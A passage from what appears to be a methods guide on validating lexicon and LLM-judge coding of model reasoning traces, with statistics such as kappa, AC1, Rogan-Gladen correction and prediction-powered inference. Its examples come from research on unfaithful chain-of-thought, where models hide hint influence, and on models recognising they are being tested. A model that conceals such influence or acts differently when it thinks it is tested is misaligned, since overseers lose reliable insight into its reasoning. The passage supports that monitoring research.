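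The reviewer found verification in 6 of the 81 traces. The detector found 4 of those 6 and wrongly credited 12 other traces with verification. Its precision on these traces was therefore 4 out of 16, or 25%, and its recall was 4 out of 6, or 67%. All 12 errors occurred because the detector treats any repeated calculation as a check, even when the model is stuck in a loop. The reviewer chose the traces partly by looking at the detectors' flags, so these percentages don't describe the full set.

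Adeniji and colleagues then had two annotators code 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing any labels. The detector's kappa was 0.28 with one annotator and −0.18 with the other, which is worse than chance. Because these traces were chosen at random, the reviewer's choice of traces can't fully explain the low agreement in the first review. The annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.29. Since they didn't agree on what counts as verification, the detector's accuracy is uncertain.

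The same annotators had similar trouble with quiet replacement. They agreed on whether an event qualified in only 24 of 42 cases (κ = 0.17), but they agreed on which value the model had carried forward in 32 of 35. The value carried forward is visible in the trace, while deciding whether an event qualifies also requires judging whether the model noticed the error. Dividing a difficult code into narrower questions may therefore help more than adding expressions to the lexicon.

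Kappa is also hard to interpret when a code is rare. Suppose two readers code 100 traces and disagree on six, and each reader says "yes" in three of those six. The table shows the results for a rare code and a common one, along with AC1, an alternative to kappa devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet.

| | Rare code | Common code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say yes | 2 | 47 |
| Both say no | 92 | 47 |
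| Disagree | 6 | 6 |
| Observed agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Chance agreement under kappa | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Chance agreement under AC1 | 0.095 | 0.50 |
| AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

With the rare code, each reader said "no" to 95 traces, so chance agreement is high and kappa is low even though they agreed on 94%. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in 1990 in *High Agreement but Low Kappa*. The low value reflects a real difficulty, since the readers agreed on only two of the eight traces that either of them coded "yes". But it is also unstable, because changing one of the six disagreements to a shared "yes" would raise kappa from 0.37 to 0.52.

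AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

p_e = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average share of texts that the two readers code "yes". Gwet reasons that readers agree by chance only when they guess, and that they rarely need to guess if nearly all the texts clearly fall outside the code. Chance agreement is highest, at 0.5, when π is 0.5 and approaches zero as the code becomes rarer, so AC1 stays close to the raw agreement for rare codes.

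This makes AC1 more stable than kappa, but it also gives a higher score to a lexicon that finds nothing. For the 81 reviewed traces in Adeniji and colleagues' audit, the published counts give an AC1 of 0.77 and a kappa of 0.29. A detector that never reported verification would have agreed with the reviewer on 75 of those traces, giving an AC1 of 0.92 and a kappa of zero. A researcher who chose between the two by AC1 would therefore pick the detector that finds nothing. For a rare code, it is better to report both statistics with the four counts behind them, so that others can calculate precision and recall.

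The choice of statistic matters less when the sample contains plenty of positive cases. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used an LLM judge to find traces in which a model writes that it may be taking a test. One author checked 35 traces that the judge had flagged and 15 that it had not. The author and the judge agreed on 47 of the 50, for an AC1 of 0.892. Kappa for the same counts is about 0.86, close to the AC1 because most of the sampled traces were positive cases.

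This sample provides good evidence of the judge's precision, with 32 of 35 flags confirmed, but little evidence of its recall. The author confirmed all 15 unflagged traces, but with so few checked, up to 18% of unflagged traces could still be misses. If the judge flagged 100 of 1,000 similar traces, about 91 flags would be right, but as many as 163 of the other 900 traces could be misses, which would make recall as low as 36%. Donnelly and colleagues say they designed the sample to test agreement on the kinds of cases the judge flags, not to represent how common those cases are.

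A code that applies to almost every text causes the opposite problem. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, used an LLM judge to code how a model argued in 452 spoken conversations about feminism. They refined the judge's instructions on 38 hand-coded transcripts and tested it on 19 others. The judge agreed with the main coder on 92.1% of codes on average, and with a second coder on 90.1%.

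But the judge found one of the techniques, reframing the user's point, in 98% of the conversations. If that figure is right, a judge that always answered "yes" would also be right about 98% of the time. In a typical sample of 19 transcripts, probably none, or perhaps one, would lack reframing, so the sample can't show whether the judge correctly answers "no" when reframing is absent. To find out, Frantzi and colleagues could have read the roughly nine conversations in which the judge found no reframing, along with a sample of the rest.

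## Comparing the lexicon with a second way of coding

Human readers can check a few hundred traces, but a second automated coder can code the whole collection. Researchers usually choose an LLM judge, though another lexicon or a trained classifier would also work. They run the lexicon and the second coder on the same texts and see whether the finding changes. If one model endorses the professor more often than another according to both the lexicon and the judge, the finding doesn't depend on which of the two the researcher picked.

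The comparison measures how often the two coders agree, but it doesn't show which one is right. Suppose a code is either yes or no, and each coder gets 20% of traces wrong. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 68% of traces (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they make exactly the same errors, they will agree on every trace, even though both are wrong on 20% of them. Disagreement is more informative, because if both coders are meant to follow the same definition, one of them is wrong on each trace where they differ. If they differ on 30% of traces, their error rates add up to at least 30%.

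### Three rates from one set of traces

Young compared three automated coders on the same 10,276 traces, all from runs in which one of 12 models switched to a wrong answer that a hint had suggested. The first coder used only Young's patterns. It applied 34 of the 38, because the other four cover a type of hint that the comparison leaves out. The second, the pipeline, applied the same patterns and sent every trace that matched none to a panel of three LLM judges (GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash), which decided by majority vote. The third, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, judged all the traces on its own.

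The patterns alone coded 74.4% of traces as acknowledging the hint, the pipeline coded 82.6% and Sonnet coded 69.7%. The pipeline's rate can't be lower than the patterns' rate, because the panel receives only traces that no pattern matched and so can't overturn a false match.

False matches are likely, because several patterns repeat the wording of the hints. In Young's *Lie to Me*, the professor hint begins "A Stanford professor who is an expert in", and one of the patterns for it is "stanford professor". Any trace that copies out the prompt therefore counts as acknowledging the hint. Young tested the patterns on runs without hints to limit false matches, but that test couldn't reveal this problem because the prompts contained no hint to copy.

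The table gives the rates for each model, with its rank in parentheses.

| Model | Patterns alone | Pipeline | Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% (1) | 68.3% (7) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% (2) | 89.9% (1) |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 93.2% | 96.0% (3) | 75.3% (4) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% (4) | 74.8% (5) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 94.7% (5) | 84.9% (2) |
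| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.5% | 91.2% (6) | 73.1% (6) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9% | 80.2% (7) | 56.9% (10) |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 67.6% | 75.1% (8) | 62.8% (8) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% (9) | 81.0% (3) |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5% | 67.4% (10) | 60.9% (9) |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1% | 66.5% (11) | 56.3% (11) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% (12) | 39.7% (12) |

Young observes that the cheapest and most expensive coders, the patterns and Sonnet, agree more closely with each other than either does with the pipeline. This is true of their overall rates, which are only 4.7 points apart, but not of individual traces. The patterns and the pipeline disagree on 8.2% of traces, the ones the panel added. The patterns and Sonnet must disagree on at least 13.7%, because the patterns' rate is 29 points higher than Sonnet's for Qwen3.5-27B and 23 points lower for Nemotron. Their overall rates are close because these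 differences mostly cancel out.

### Which findings survive

Some of Young's findings hold under both the pipeline and Sonnet. Seed-1.6-Flash comes last in each ranking, and the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models acknowledge hints more often than the older ones.

The ranking of the two OLMo models reverses when the coding method changes. By Sonnet's rates, which *Lie to Me* uses for its main results, the 32-billion-parameter model leads the 7-billion one by 24 points. Young cites this gap in discussing what makes a model faithful. Under the pipeline, the larger model is 8 points behind.

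The two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two coders, but Qwen3.5-27B drops from first to seventh and OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Someone looking for a model whose reasoning is easy to monitor would choose differently depending on which ranking they used.

The finding about types of hint also depends on the coding method. *Lie to Me* concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge social pressure, meaning a professor's opinion or their own supposed earlier answer. Sonnet's rates for those hints are 54% and 36%, the two lowest of the five types. Under the pipeline, the professor hint has the highest rate, at 97%.

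*Why Models Know But Don't Say*, which uses simple keyword lists on nearly the same cases, also ranks the professor as the most openly acknowledged hint. Keywords for this hint appear in both the trace and the final answer in 58.8% of cases and are absent from both in only 2.4%. The paper concedes that the reversal may come from the measuring instruments rather than the models.

### Calculating kappa for the professor hint

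The table below shows how the pipeline and Sonnet coded the same traces, by type of hint. In the metadata hint, the suggested answer appears in a tag that looks like part of the dataset. In the grader hint, it is presented as the answer an automated grading system expects, and in the unauthorized-access hint, it is presented as coming from a database of answers.

| Hint | Both yes | Pipeline only | Sonnet only | Both no | Kappa |
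| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professor's opinion | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 0.06 |
| Earlier answer | 179 | 267 | 52 | 152 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 773 | 151 | 297 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 0.42 |
| Unauthorized access | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 | 0.35 |

For the professor hint, the two coders agree on 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 of 2,034 traces, so p_o = 0.565. The pipeline says yes to 1,978 traces (97.2%) and Sonnet to 1,097 (53.9%). By chance they would agree on "yes" in 0.972 × 0.539 = 0.524 of traces and on "no" in 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.013, so p_e = 0.537. That gives

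κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

This kappa counts as "slight" agreement on Landis and Koch's widely used scale, but the two coders' choices are clearly related. The pipeline codes as yes all but two of the 1,097 traces that Sonnet codes as yes. If the codes were unrelated, about 30 of those traces would be among the 56 that the pipeline codes as no. Kappa is low because the pipeline codes yes so much more often than Sonnet does. Even if the pipeline had coded all 1,097 as yes, kappa would reach only 0.064.

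The grader hint shows the opposite pattern. The coders disagree on 543 of 2,829 traces, or 19%, but their rates are close, at 81% and 78%, because the disagreements go in both directions and largely cancel out. Young also applies McNemar's test, which checks whether the coders' rates differ by comparing only the two kinds of disagreement, and finds a significant difference for every type of hint. If the 543 disagreements had divided evenly, the test would have found no difference, even though the coders would still have disagreed on almost a fifth of the traces.

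### Mention against endorsement

Young attributes the gaps to the difference between mentioning the hint and depending on it, or at least endorsing it, since the judges see only the text. The judges are prompted to decide whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the trace relies on it to reach the answer. A judge should therefore answer no when the hint is mentioned in the trace but is rejected, doubted or checked by separate reasoning.

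This explanation fits the professor hint well. In nearly all the disagreements, the pipeline accepts a trace and Sonnet doesn't, as one would expect if most traces mention the professor and only some rely on him. The explanation also fits the hint about an earlier answer. In Young's example, a model notes that it previously chose C, says it will look at the problem afresh, calculates an equilibrium constant and chooses C again. A pattern matches "previously answered", but Sonnet treats the calculation as independent.

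Sonnet accepted 722 traces that the pipeline didn't, and different definitions can't explain this. None of these traces matched a pattern, so each went to the panel, which used the same prompt as Sonnet. They make up 40% of the 1,791 traces the panel rejected and about a quarter of all disagreements between the pipeline and Sonnet.

Some of the differences between the judges may reflect how much of the trace each could read. Young cut traces to 4,000 characters for the panel and 8,000 for Sonnet, whose copy kept the beginning and end. At roughly four characters per token, the panel read about 1,000 tokens, and most of the models typically wrote at least that much. The panel's copy could easily have left out an endorsement near the end.

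Others may be errors by Sonnet. In one of Young's examples for the metadata hint, the reason given for choosing D is that it seems "most consistent with the expected format". Sonnet takes this as an implicit reference to the hidden answer key, but the phrase could also refer to the format of a multiple-choice question. Young's claim that the coders differ because they measure different things, not because of measurement error, is therefore too strong.

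Even if a coder identified mention or endorsement perfectly, the results might not measure faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. On multi-step reasoning tasks, many traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. For some models, more than half did.

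### Emphatic words in 85 interviews

A second coder can also overturn a correlation. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) studied human speech rather than reasoning traces, but its lexicon worked in the same way. The study used 85 YouTube interviews from 2016 to 2026 with the investors Ray Dalio and Cathie Wood, the economist Kenneth Rogoff and the geopolitical analyst Peter Zeihan. After Chen used a language model to remove the interviewers' words, 32,625 sentences remained.

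Chen used the lexicon to count negative words, such as "crisis" and "collapse", and emphatic words, such as "absolutely" and "never". For each speaker, Chen calculated how closely the monthly scores for the two kinds of words rose and fell together. The correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match, so all four speakers seem to sound more certain when they are pessimistic.

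Chen repeated the test with two published lists of certainty words, one from the text-analysis program LIWC-22 and one from the linguist Ken Hyland. The correlations were again high, from 0.63 to 0.97. But all three lexicons count words without regard to context, so comparing them couldn't reveal errors caused by ignoring it.

An LLM judge, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, then coded every sentence as positive, negative or neutral and as emphatic, hedged or neutral. Chen correlated the monthly shares of negative and emphatic sentences.

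| Speaker | Negative and emphatic, lexicon | Negative and emphatic, judge | Negative and hedged, judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dalio | 0.851 | 0.206 | 0.296 |
| Wood | 0.725 | −0.514 | 0.679 |
| Rogoff | 0.917 | 0.063 | 0.875 |
| Zeihan | 0.932 | −0.223 | 0.722 |

None of the judge's correlations between negative and emphatic sentences was statistically significant. Negative months contained more hedging, and this result was significant for everyone except Dalio. Chen concludes that the original finding was an artefact of counting words.

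The fall from 0.851 to 0.206 may partly result from how the scores are calculated. In Chen's formula as printed, a month's score is the number of matches across all its interviews, multiplied by 30,000 and divided by the average length of one interview. The score therefore grows with the number of interviews. Suppose Dalio gives one interview in January and five in February, all equally long, with 100 negative and 40 emphatic words in each. Both scores would rise fivefold, although he used these words at the same rate.

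If Chen's software follows the printed formula, variation in the number of interviews moves all the lexicon's scores up and down together. This would help explain why hedging words also correlated strongly with negative words under the lexicon, at 0.80 to 0.88. The judge's scores don't have this problem because they are shares of sentences. Recalculating the lexicon's scores per thousand words would show how much of the fall remains.

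The sentence-level evidence doesn't depend on the formula. The lexicon flagged 547 of Dalio's sentences as certain, but the judge classed 223 of them (41%) differently, 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral. In one of the 223, Dalio says he can be "never absolutely totally confident". The lexicon's negation rule covered "never", but it reversed only positive and negative words, such as "stable" and "crisis", and not expressions of certainty. "Never" was also on the list of emphatic words, so the lexicon counted it as further evidence of Dalio's confidence.

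Other errors came from words with two meanings and from softening words that the lexicon didn't account for. In "a certain body", "certain" means "particular", not "sure", and "sort of clear" is weaker than "clear". Chen argues that such errors are concentrated in Dalio's negative passages, which would create a false correlation, but gives no count to support this. The audit covers only flagged sentences, so it can't measure how many expressions of certainty the lexicon missed.

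### What supports the judge

Neither Young nor Chen checked the judge against human labels. Chen instead compared the judge with another model, GPT-5.4, on ten random samples of 100 sentences, and found no significant difference between the average correlations the two models produced. This doesn't show that the models gave the same codes, because two judges could label entirely different sentences as negative and hedged and still produce the same correlation.

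The correlations in this check also fit poorly with Chen's conclusion. Within the samples, negative sentences were slightly more likely to be emphatic (correlations of 0.18 for Doubao and 0.12 for GPT-5.4) but no more likely to be hedged (about 0.01 for both models). This neither confirms nor refutes the monthly result, because correlations across sentences can differ from correlations across months.

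Chen recommends using LLMs from different companies to validate one another where human coding is too expensive. This would catch errors peculiar to one model but not those the models share, and there may be many of these, since the models learn from overlapping text and receive the same prompt. If the prompt defines hedging badly, two models that follow it well will agree on the wrong code.

The prompt matters for Young's results too. Young's rule that a hint doesn't count if the model checks it by separate reasoning could by itself determine how the judge codes many of the 883 disputed professor traces, and another researcher might reasonably leave it out. The prompt also states that the model changed its answer to match the hint. With this information, the judge may detect more signs of influence, or it may treat a vague phrase as one. A researcher can test both effects by removing the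 rule and the statement one at a time and rerunning the judge on the same traces.

Rewording the prompt shows how sensitive the judge is, but people still have to decide which codes are right. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026)  checked an LLM judge of reasoning traces against hand-grading. The judge, GPT-5-mini, looked for statements in which the model Qwen3-32B recognises that it is being tested, and coded whether the model thinks the test concerns its capabilities or its safety. The hand-graders saw neither the judge's codes nor the experimental condition. Agreement between the hand-graders and the judge on awareness had a kappa of 0.80 across 40 traces. On 54 other traces, kappa was 0.80 for a capabilities test and 0.81 for a safety test, with intervals from about 0.62 to 0.96.

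These results make the judge far more credible than agreement with another model would. They also show why the check should cover every condition. Zhuang and Aranguri altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested in one condition and more aware in another. The judge's exact agreement with hand-grading was 91.7% without this intervention, 80.0% when it reduced awareness and 72.7% when it increased awareness. With only 54 traces across the three conditions, these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the judge is least accurate in the condition where the intervention changes the text most.

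Human labels can settle disagreements between the lexicon and the judge only if the annotators agree with one another. Adeniji and colleagues' annotators did not agree on verification.

### Sampling and reading the disagreements

A researcher first divides the traces into the four groups in Young's table (both yes, lexicon only, judge only and both no) and draws a random sample from each. Small groups can be included in full. If the study compares models or conditions, the sample should include enough traces from each, since one model with long traces could otherwise supply most of the disagreements. Two readers then code the sample without seeing how the lexicon or the judge coded it.

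Suppose readers do this for the 2,034 professor traces, using endorsement as the code. The group sizes below are Young's, but the readers' results are invented.

| Group | Traces | Read | Endorsements found | Estimated endorsements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both yes | 1,095 | 100 | 95 | 1,040 |
| Pipeline only | 883 | 100 | 30 | 265 |
| Sonnet only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both no | 54 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
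| Total | 2,034 | 256 | 130 | 1,310 |

The estimated endorsement rate is 64%, compared with 97% from the pipeline and 54% from Sonnet. The pipeline finds almost every endorsement, but only 66% of the traces it accepts are endorsements. Sonnet's precision is 95% and its recall is 79%. In the readers' sample of 100 pipeline-only traces, 30 were endorsements, which is compatible with a true share of 22% to 40%. That range alone would put the overall rate between 61% and 69%.

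Reading only the disagreements would be enough to show that Sonnet is the more accurate coder here. Where the coders agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those traces can't affect the difference in their accuracy. Sonnet is right on roughly 70% of the 883 pipeline-only traces, which puts its overall accuracy about 17 points above the pipeline's.

But the disagreements alone can't show how accurate either coder is. If the readers had found endorsements in only 60 of the 100 traces that both coders accepted, the estimated rate would be 46%, lower than either coder's figure. Young recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, instead of a single rate. The range shows how much the result depends on the coder, but the true rate may lie outside it.

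For each disagreement, the readers also record why it arose, because the remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The coders follow different definitions | the trace mentions the professor, then works out B for itself | choose one definition or report two codes under separate names |
| The lexicon is wrong | "a certain body" counts as certainty | change the expression |
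| The judge is wrong | the endorsement comes after the point where the software cut the trace | give the judge the whole trace |
| The text is ambiguous | "the expected format" may or may not refer to the hint | clarify the definition or report how many cases remain unclear |

If most disagreements come from different definitions, adding or removing expressions won't help. Researchers could instead report that 97% of traces mention the professor and 54% endorse him, if they have checked each figure against human labels for that code. If most disagreements come from errors in the lexicon, sorting them by the expression that matched will show which expressions to revise first. In Chen's study, this might mean keeping "certainly" and dropping "certain".

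Any change to the lexicon or the judge's prompt needs a new accuracy check on unused traces. Higher agreement between the lexicon and the judge is a poor goal for these revisions, because a revision can raise agreement by making one reproduce the other's mistakes. Parikh dropped a codebook revision for a similar reason.

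## Carrying the lexicon's error into the claim

A lexicon with known errors can still give the right rate by luck. In the earlier check, the lexicon flagged 200 of 1,000 traces, with 40 false matches and 40 missed endorsements, so its rate of 20% was correct. Its recall was 80% and its specificity 95% (760 of the 800 traces without an endorsement). If recall and specificity stay the same for other models, the errors no longer cancel out when the true rate differs from 20%. The table gives each figure as a share of all traces.

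| True rate | Endorsements flagged | False matches | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4% | 4.75% | 8.75% |
| 20% | 16% | 4% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 2.5% | 42.5% |

The observed rate is too high when endorsements are rare, because nearly every trace could produce a false match, and too low when they are common, because misses outnumber false matches. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two errors cancel at a true rate of (1 − specificity) / (2 − recall − specificity), which for this lexicon is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%.

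The same errors also shrink differences, so a true gap of 45 percentage points between the top and bottom rows becomes an observed gap of about 34. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed communication studies that used trained classifiers and found that they largely ignored misclassification.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The observed rate is the sum of the endorsements the lexicon catches and the false matches it makes:

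observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the top row of the table, this is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5%.

The correction assumes that the human labels are right and that the lexicon's recall and specificity are the same on the texts being scored as on the texts the readers checked. The code can be more common in one set than in the other, so the correction is useful for new texts that nobody has read. If the readers sampled the same collection the researcher wants to describe, their weighted results already estimate the true rate, as the 160 + 40 endorsements did in the earlier check.

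The correction divides by recall + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, so it becomes unstable when J is small. If J is 0, the lexicon flags endorsements no more often than other traces, and its output contains no information about the true rate. If J is 0.2, the correction multiplies any random error in the observed rate by five.

The human check adds uncertainty of its own. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

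[p(1 − p)/n + t²r(1 − r)/m + (1 − t)²s(1 − s)/k] / J²

Here p is the observed rate among n texts, t is the corrected rate, r is recall measured on m texts that belong to the code, and s is specificity measured on k texts that don't.

They apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test for HIV. A separate study of the test had found a recall of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. The corrected rate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from below zero to nearly 10%. About 80% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on only 32 people without HIV. A lexicon for a rare code has the same weakness, so the readers need to check many texts that don't belong to the code.

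When the observed rate is lower than the estimated rate of false matches, the corrected rate is negative. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tested whether the titles that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For the film dataset MovieLens, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but an equally unreliable estimate that happens to be positive looks normal.

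Correcting for a coder's errors can change low rates substantially, even when the coder is good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an LLM judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge's recall was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. At these values, the formula lowers an observed rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves an observed rate of 20% almost unchanged. The paper reports raw and corrected rates side by side, so readers can see how much the correction matters.

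*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's original confidence interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts. Another option is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples both the scored texts and the human labels and recalculates the rate each time.

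### A difference that comes from the lexicon

Suppose Model X and Model Y each endorse the professor in 20% of 1,000 traces. The lexicon's specificity is 95% for both models, but its recall is 90% for Model X and 60% for Model Y, perhaps because the researcher found the lexicon's expressions in Model X's traces.

| | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsements flagged | 0.90 × 20% = 18% | 0.60 × 20% = 12% |
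| False matches | 0.05 × 80% = 4% | 0.05 × 80% = 4% |
| Observed rate | 22% | 16% |
| Corrected rate | (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 20% | (0.16 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 20% |

The standard error of the difference between the observed rates is about 1.75 percentage points, so z = 6 / 1.75 ≈ 3.4. If the lexicon were equally accurate for both models, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand studies. Coding more traces would make the false finding more significant, because the error is in the lexicon rather than the sample.

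Correcting each model's figure with its own recall removes the difference but adds uncertainty. If the readers measured recall on 100 endorsements and specificity on 100 other traces for each model, the standard error of the corrected difference would be about 5 points. The study could no longer detect a real difference of 6 points, although the uncorrected figures had seemed to show one.

Pooling the human labels and using one recall for both models would take less work, but it makes the false difference larger. With the average recall of 75%, the corrected rates are 24.3% and 15.7%, so the gap grows from 6 points to 8.6.

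Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with an LLM judge. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate according to the answer key. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's, with a J of 0.38 against 0.09.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
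| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made a wrong result look even stronger, while the separate corrections were too uncertain to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting recall, specificity and J for each model, along with the difference in J between models and its interval. If that interval excludes zero, a shared correction is hard to defend.

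A shared correction can be unsafe even when the interval includes zero. The interval included zero on mathematics questions, where the models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Two coders with the same J can also make opposite errors. If the true rate is 20%, a coder with 90% recall and 60% specificity gives an observed rate of 50%, while a coder with 60% recall and 90% specificity gives 20%, although J is 0.5 for both.

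### False matches in long traces

Differences in trace length can cause differential error even when both models use the same wording. Suppose a lexicon produces 0.05 chance matches per thousand words. If these fall at random, the probability that a trace of L thousand words contains at least one is 1 − e^(−0.05L). Now suppose one model writes 2,000 words per trace and another writes 10,000, each endorses the professor in 20% of its traces, once per trace, and the lexicon catches every endorsement.

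| | 2,000 words | 10,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of at least one false match | 9.5% | 39.3% |
| Observed endorsement rate | 27.6% | 51.5% |
| Flagged traces per thousand words | 0.138 | 0.051 |

The two models endorse the professor equally often, but by the usual yes-or-no code the wordier model appears almost twice as deferential as the terser one. Dividing by length reverses the ranking, and the terser model appears almost three times as deferential.

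Dividing by length fails because a model decides only once whether to endorse the professor, while the risk of a false match grows with length. Counting every match, instead of recording whether there is one, would give both models 0.05 false matches per thousand words. But the real endorsements would still be divided by length, giving 0.10 per thousand words for the terser model and 0.02 for the wordier one.

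It is better to measure the lexicon's errors separately for short and long traces. In this example, specificity is 90.5% for the shorter traces and 60.7% for the longer ones, and the Rogan-Gladen correction using these figures brings both rates back to 20%. Comparing only traces of similar length would also help, but it would exclude much of the data if one model is nearly always wordier. Recall can also vary with length, because a longer trace may state the same endorsement in several ways and the lexicon needs to match only one of them.

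Error rates can also change from the beginning of a trace to the end. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini judge whether 594,690 steps in solutions to mathematics problems were sound, and compared its judgments with existing human labels. GPT-5-mini overstated the share of sound steps by 2.7 percentage points in the first fifth of a solution and understated it by 32.2 points in the last fifth (59.9%, compared with 92.1% for the human labels). It also understated the share by about 30 points for steps of more than 200 characters. A lexicon would make different errors, but its average error rate could hide a similar pattern.

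### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach measures how far the automatic rate is from the human rate on a random sample, then adjusts the automatic rate for the whole collection. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimate for an average as

estimate = automatic rate on all the unlabelled texts − (automatic rate − human rate) on the labelled texts

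Suppose a model produces 10,400 traces, and readers code a random 400 of them. The table shows the results for two lexicons, one with 90% recall and one with 60%, both with 95% specificity.

| | Recall 90% | Recall 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexicon's rate on the other 10,000 traces | 22% | 16% |
| Lexicon's rate on the 400 | 22% | 16% |
| Readers' rate on the 400 | 20% | 20% |
| Combined estimate | 22 − 2 = 20% | 16 + 4 = 20% |
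| 95% interval, combined | ± 2.5 points | ± 3.4 points |
| 95% interval, readers alone | ± 3.9 points | ± 3.9 points |

With the better lexicon, 400 human labels are about as informative as 960 without it, while the worse lexicon adds little. At a true rate of 20%, a lexicon that miscodes more than about 16% of traces makes the basic estimate less precise than the human labels alone. An extension called PPI++ avoids this by giving the automatic codes less weight when they are poor.

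The method assumes that the labelled traces are a random sample of the collection and that nobody used them to build the lexicon, so a held-out set works but a development set doesn't. It assumes nothing about why the lexicon errs. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) checked the method independently and found that its intervals contained the true value as often as they should, unlike those of an earlier method for the same purpose.

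Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. With the better lexicon and the same 400 labels, the Rogan-Gladen interval would be about ± 2.9 points, compared with ± 2.5 for prediction-powered inference.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it tolerates changes in how common the code is. Suppose the 400 labelled traces came from an older model that endorses the professor in 40% of its traces. The better lexicon would flag 39% of them, so prediction-powered inference would add 1 point to the new model's 22%, giving 23%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 20%, provided that recall and specificity hadn't changed. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice if readers can label a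 sample of the traces being scored. Otherwise, the Rogan-Gladen correction is safer, although nobody will have checked that recall and specificity are the same for those traces.

In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7, when the true lead was 4.8. So even after this kind of correction, results can be misleading if the coder is very poor.

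### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to relate a code to several variables at once, such as the model, the strength of the hint and the length of the trace. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed design-based supervised learning for this kind of analysis in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. The method has four steps.

1. Readers code a random sample in which the researcher knows each trace's probability of selection.
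2. A statistical model learns to predict the readers' code from the lexicon's output and other features, such as length. Cross-fitting ensures that it never predicts a trace it learned from.
3. Every trace receives a corrected score. For a trace nobody read, this is the prediction. For a trace that readers coded, it is prediction + (human code − prediction) / probability of selection.
4. The researcher analyses the corrected scores in place of the lexicon's codes.

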